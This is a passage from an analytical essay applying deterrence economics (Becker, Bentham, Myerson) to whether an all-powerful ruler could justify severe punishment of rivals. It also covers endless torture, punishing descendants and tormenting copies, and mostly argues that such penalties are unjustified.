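| 0.1 | 15% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 83% | 99.98% |

A ruler who cares a thousandth as much about his enemy as about himself could justify the smaller penalty quite easily, but to justify the larger one he would need it to prevent almost two thirds of attacks. As the penalty grows without limit, the required share approaches 100 per cent. If he gives his enemies no weight, the size of the penalty makes no difference to him. If he wants them to suffer, and so gives them negative weight, *c* can fall below zero. He would then punish them even if *p* were zero, without needing deterrence as a reason.

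When the threshold is this low, even a ruler with no concern for his enemies can't know whether the policy makes him safer or less safe. Some people may join a plot because they expect him to punish them whatever they do. If the policy leads one person in 4,800 to give up and another to join, the benefit disappears, and the ruler has no way of measuring effects this small.

His wealth also changes how much a future attack would harm him. The 6 in the calculation is the harm from an attack made when he was still vulnerable. If a new attack would harm him by only 0.001, a penalty that costs him 0.001 has to prevent half of such attacks to be worthwhile, even if he ignores the suffering. Spending the money on locks would probably benefit him more.

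### How severe a penalty has to be

Suppose the ruler does have a reason to punish. An attacker who gains 4 will hold back if the penalty, multiplied by the probability *r* that he suffers it, is greater than 4. The less likely he thinks punishment is, the larger the penalty must be. The table also shows what happens if 1,000 people attack anyway and each suffers the penalty with probability *r*.

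| Probability of punishment (*r*) | Penalty must exceed | Number punished per 1,000 | Total loss to those punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |

Bentham's rules for matching punishments to offences follow the same logic. A punishment has to outweigh the profit of the offence, so it has to be more severe if it is less certain or comes later. If the offender probably commits the offence habitually, the punishment should also outweigh his profit from the times he wasn't caught. But it should never be more severe than these purposes require. *Utilitarianism, Punishment, and Ideal Proportionality in Penal Law* (McHugh, 2008) describes punishment as an intrinsic evil and identifies the fifth and sixth of Bentham's thirteen rules as the ones that exclude excess.

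Becker says that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could make conviction almost certain and set the penalty just above the offender's gain. But the police and courts needed to do this are expensive. Reducing the probability of conviction, *r*, from 0.8 to 0.01 and raising the penalty from 5 to 400 leaves the expected penalty unchanged but requires far fewer police. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to punish very few of them extremely harshly. If they dislike risk, the case for this policy is even stronger.

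Becker thought this might help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. A government could save money on police with no obvious offsetting loss.

The argument is much weaker for a ruler with total power. He can watch everyone at little expense, so he doesn't need to save on police. If he catches every plotter, a penalty just above 4 is enough. His wealth makes it cheap to punish his enemies, but it also removes the main reason for punishing them harshly. Becker notes that Bentham's rule of making uncertain punishments more severe is correct if the probability of punishment is fixed. When a government can choose both the probability and the severity, it should often raise both for a more damaging offence.

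The beaten rivals are a harder case, because they acted before the ruler had this power. If they thought they had only a 1 per cent chance of being punished, a penalty of 5 would not have deterred them, and a policy adopted at the time might have set it above 400. But the ruler would have to show that they expected a penalty that severe and took it into account. If they expected a penalty of 5, raising it to 400 now could not have influenced them.

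### Why rare and extreme penalties can fail

The ruler's police will sometimes arrest the wrong person. Let *e* be the probability that someone who didn't attack is punished anyway. Myerson's account of deterrence implies that a potential attacker compares the risk of punishment if he attacks with the risk if he doesn't, so he holds back only if (*r* − *e*)*S* is above 4. If *r* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.005, the required penalty rises only from 5 to about 5.03. If *r* is 0.01, the same error rate doubles the required penalty from 400 to 800, and the people punished by mistake also suffer the full 800. If *e* is also 0.01, no penalty will deter him, because he is in just as much danger if he stays at home.

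An extreme penalty may reduce the chance of punishment. Becker, who credits the point to the economist Evsey Domar, notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very harsh. The ruler has no juries, but his informers might not report a brother if they knew the brother would be tortured. If doubling the penalty from 400 to 800 lowers the chance of punishment from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the expected penalty falls from 4 to 3.2, and an attacker who would gain 4 then has a reason to attack.

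Many offenders also seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. Becker cites estimates for seven serious US crimes that mostly showed this pattern. In his theory, offenders who respond this way like taking risks, at least within the range of punishments they faced. A small chance of an enormous penalty would then deter them less than a large chance of a moderate one, and the best policy would generally limit the penalty.

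The most dangerous effect of an extreme penalty is that it leaves people with nothing more to lose. If a ruler tortures his critics and assassins can expect no worse, a critic who is already in trouble might as well try to kill him. Bentham wanted penalties to give an offender a reason to choose the lesser of two crimes, and to do no more damage than he needed to. Myerson similarly suggests a finely graded range of responses, so that better behaviour always brings better treatment. A ruler who gives everyone the worst possible punishment cannot do this. Rebels who are losing have no reason to surrender, and their leader may choose to die fighting, so the ruler is less likely to get the chance to carry out his threat.

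Some attackers gain more than others, which gives the ruler some reason to set the penalty above the minimum. Suppose that out of a hundred attackers, ninety gain 4, nine gain 40, and one will attack whatever happens. With *r* at 0.8, a penalty just above 5 deters ninety of them and a penalty just above 50 deters ninety-nine, but raising it to 5,000 deters nobody else.

### Endless torture, descendants and copies

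For an ordinary plotter, then, a limited penalty is enough. The case for endless torture is stronger when the plotter hopes for an enormous gain. Someone who thinks he could control the universe for billions of years might value success at 4 million instead of 4. With *r* at 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed 5 million. The victim would also stand to lose far more than 6, so even a victim who cared a little about the attacker might accept such a policy. If the attacker's possible gain had no upper limit, no limited penalty would be certain to outweigh it.

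Deterrence could therefore support horrifying punishments in a struggle for unlimited power, but only if the contestants foresaw them, believed the winner would carry them out even after full reflection, and could be deterred at all. Conspirators who just want to take over a government for the rest of their lives don't meet these conditions. A ruler who has already won such a struggle could also prevent new ones by keeping anyone else from gaining the means to challenge him.

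Threatening a plotter's descendants can also deter, because many people care more about their children than about themselves. A ruler who gave no weight to the children's welfare might adopt this policy if he could not frighten their father enough in any other way. But a ruler with total power would rarely need it, since a penalty slightly above the father's gain is enough when detection is almost certain. The policy also gives the children no reason to be loyal. They suffer for what their father did however they behave, so they may decide they would be better off rebelling.

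Habryka suggested a narrower commitment. He thought it might be right to commit to destroying everything rather than hand it to whoever had most sacrificed the common good in a race for power, but only if they had made catastrophe meaningfully more likely by seizing control. Even this extreme threat would be aimed at people who could avoid it by behaving differently, unlike someone born after the plot, who couldn't have prevented it.

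Creating new victims is even harder to justify. Suppose the ruler makes a trillion copies of Bob and tortures them all. This could have deterred the original Bob only if he had foreseen it and cared about the copies, perhaps because he regarded them as himself. Even then, the ruler could have made the threat severe enough by threatening Bob alone, unless Bob stood to gain something immense. Torturing newly created strangers would not have deterred Bob at all if he didn't care about them.

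A ruler who wants only deterrence can stop increasing his prisoners' pain once more of it would no longer affect anyone's decision to attack. If he continues, he must want something other than deterrence. An obsessive hater may have no such stopping point. Becker's model shows how the best penalty changes if a punisher counts suffering as a benefit. For offenders who like risk, the best penalty is generally limited when punishment is a loss to society, but as high as possible when punishment is a net gain.

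Learning this might be enough to make the ruler stop, unless he enjoys his victory. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one reader suggested that even an all-knowing Hitler might go on hating the Jews because he enjoyed feeling superior. Another answered that Hitler could also learn that he wasn't superior. But the ruler really has beaten his rivals, so if he enjoys having them at his mercy, his enjoyment doesn't rest on a factual mistake that more knowledge would correct.
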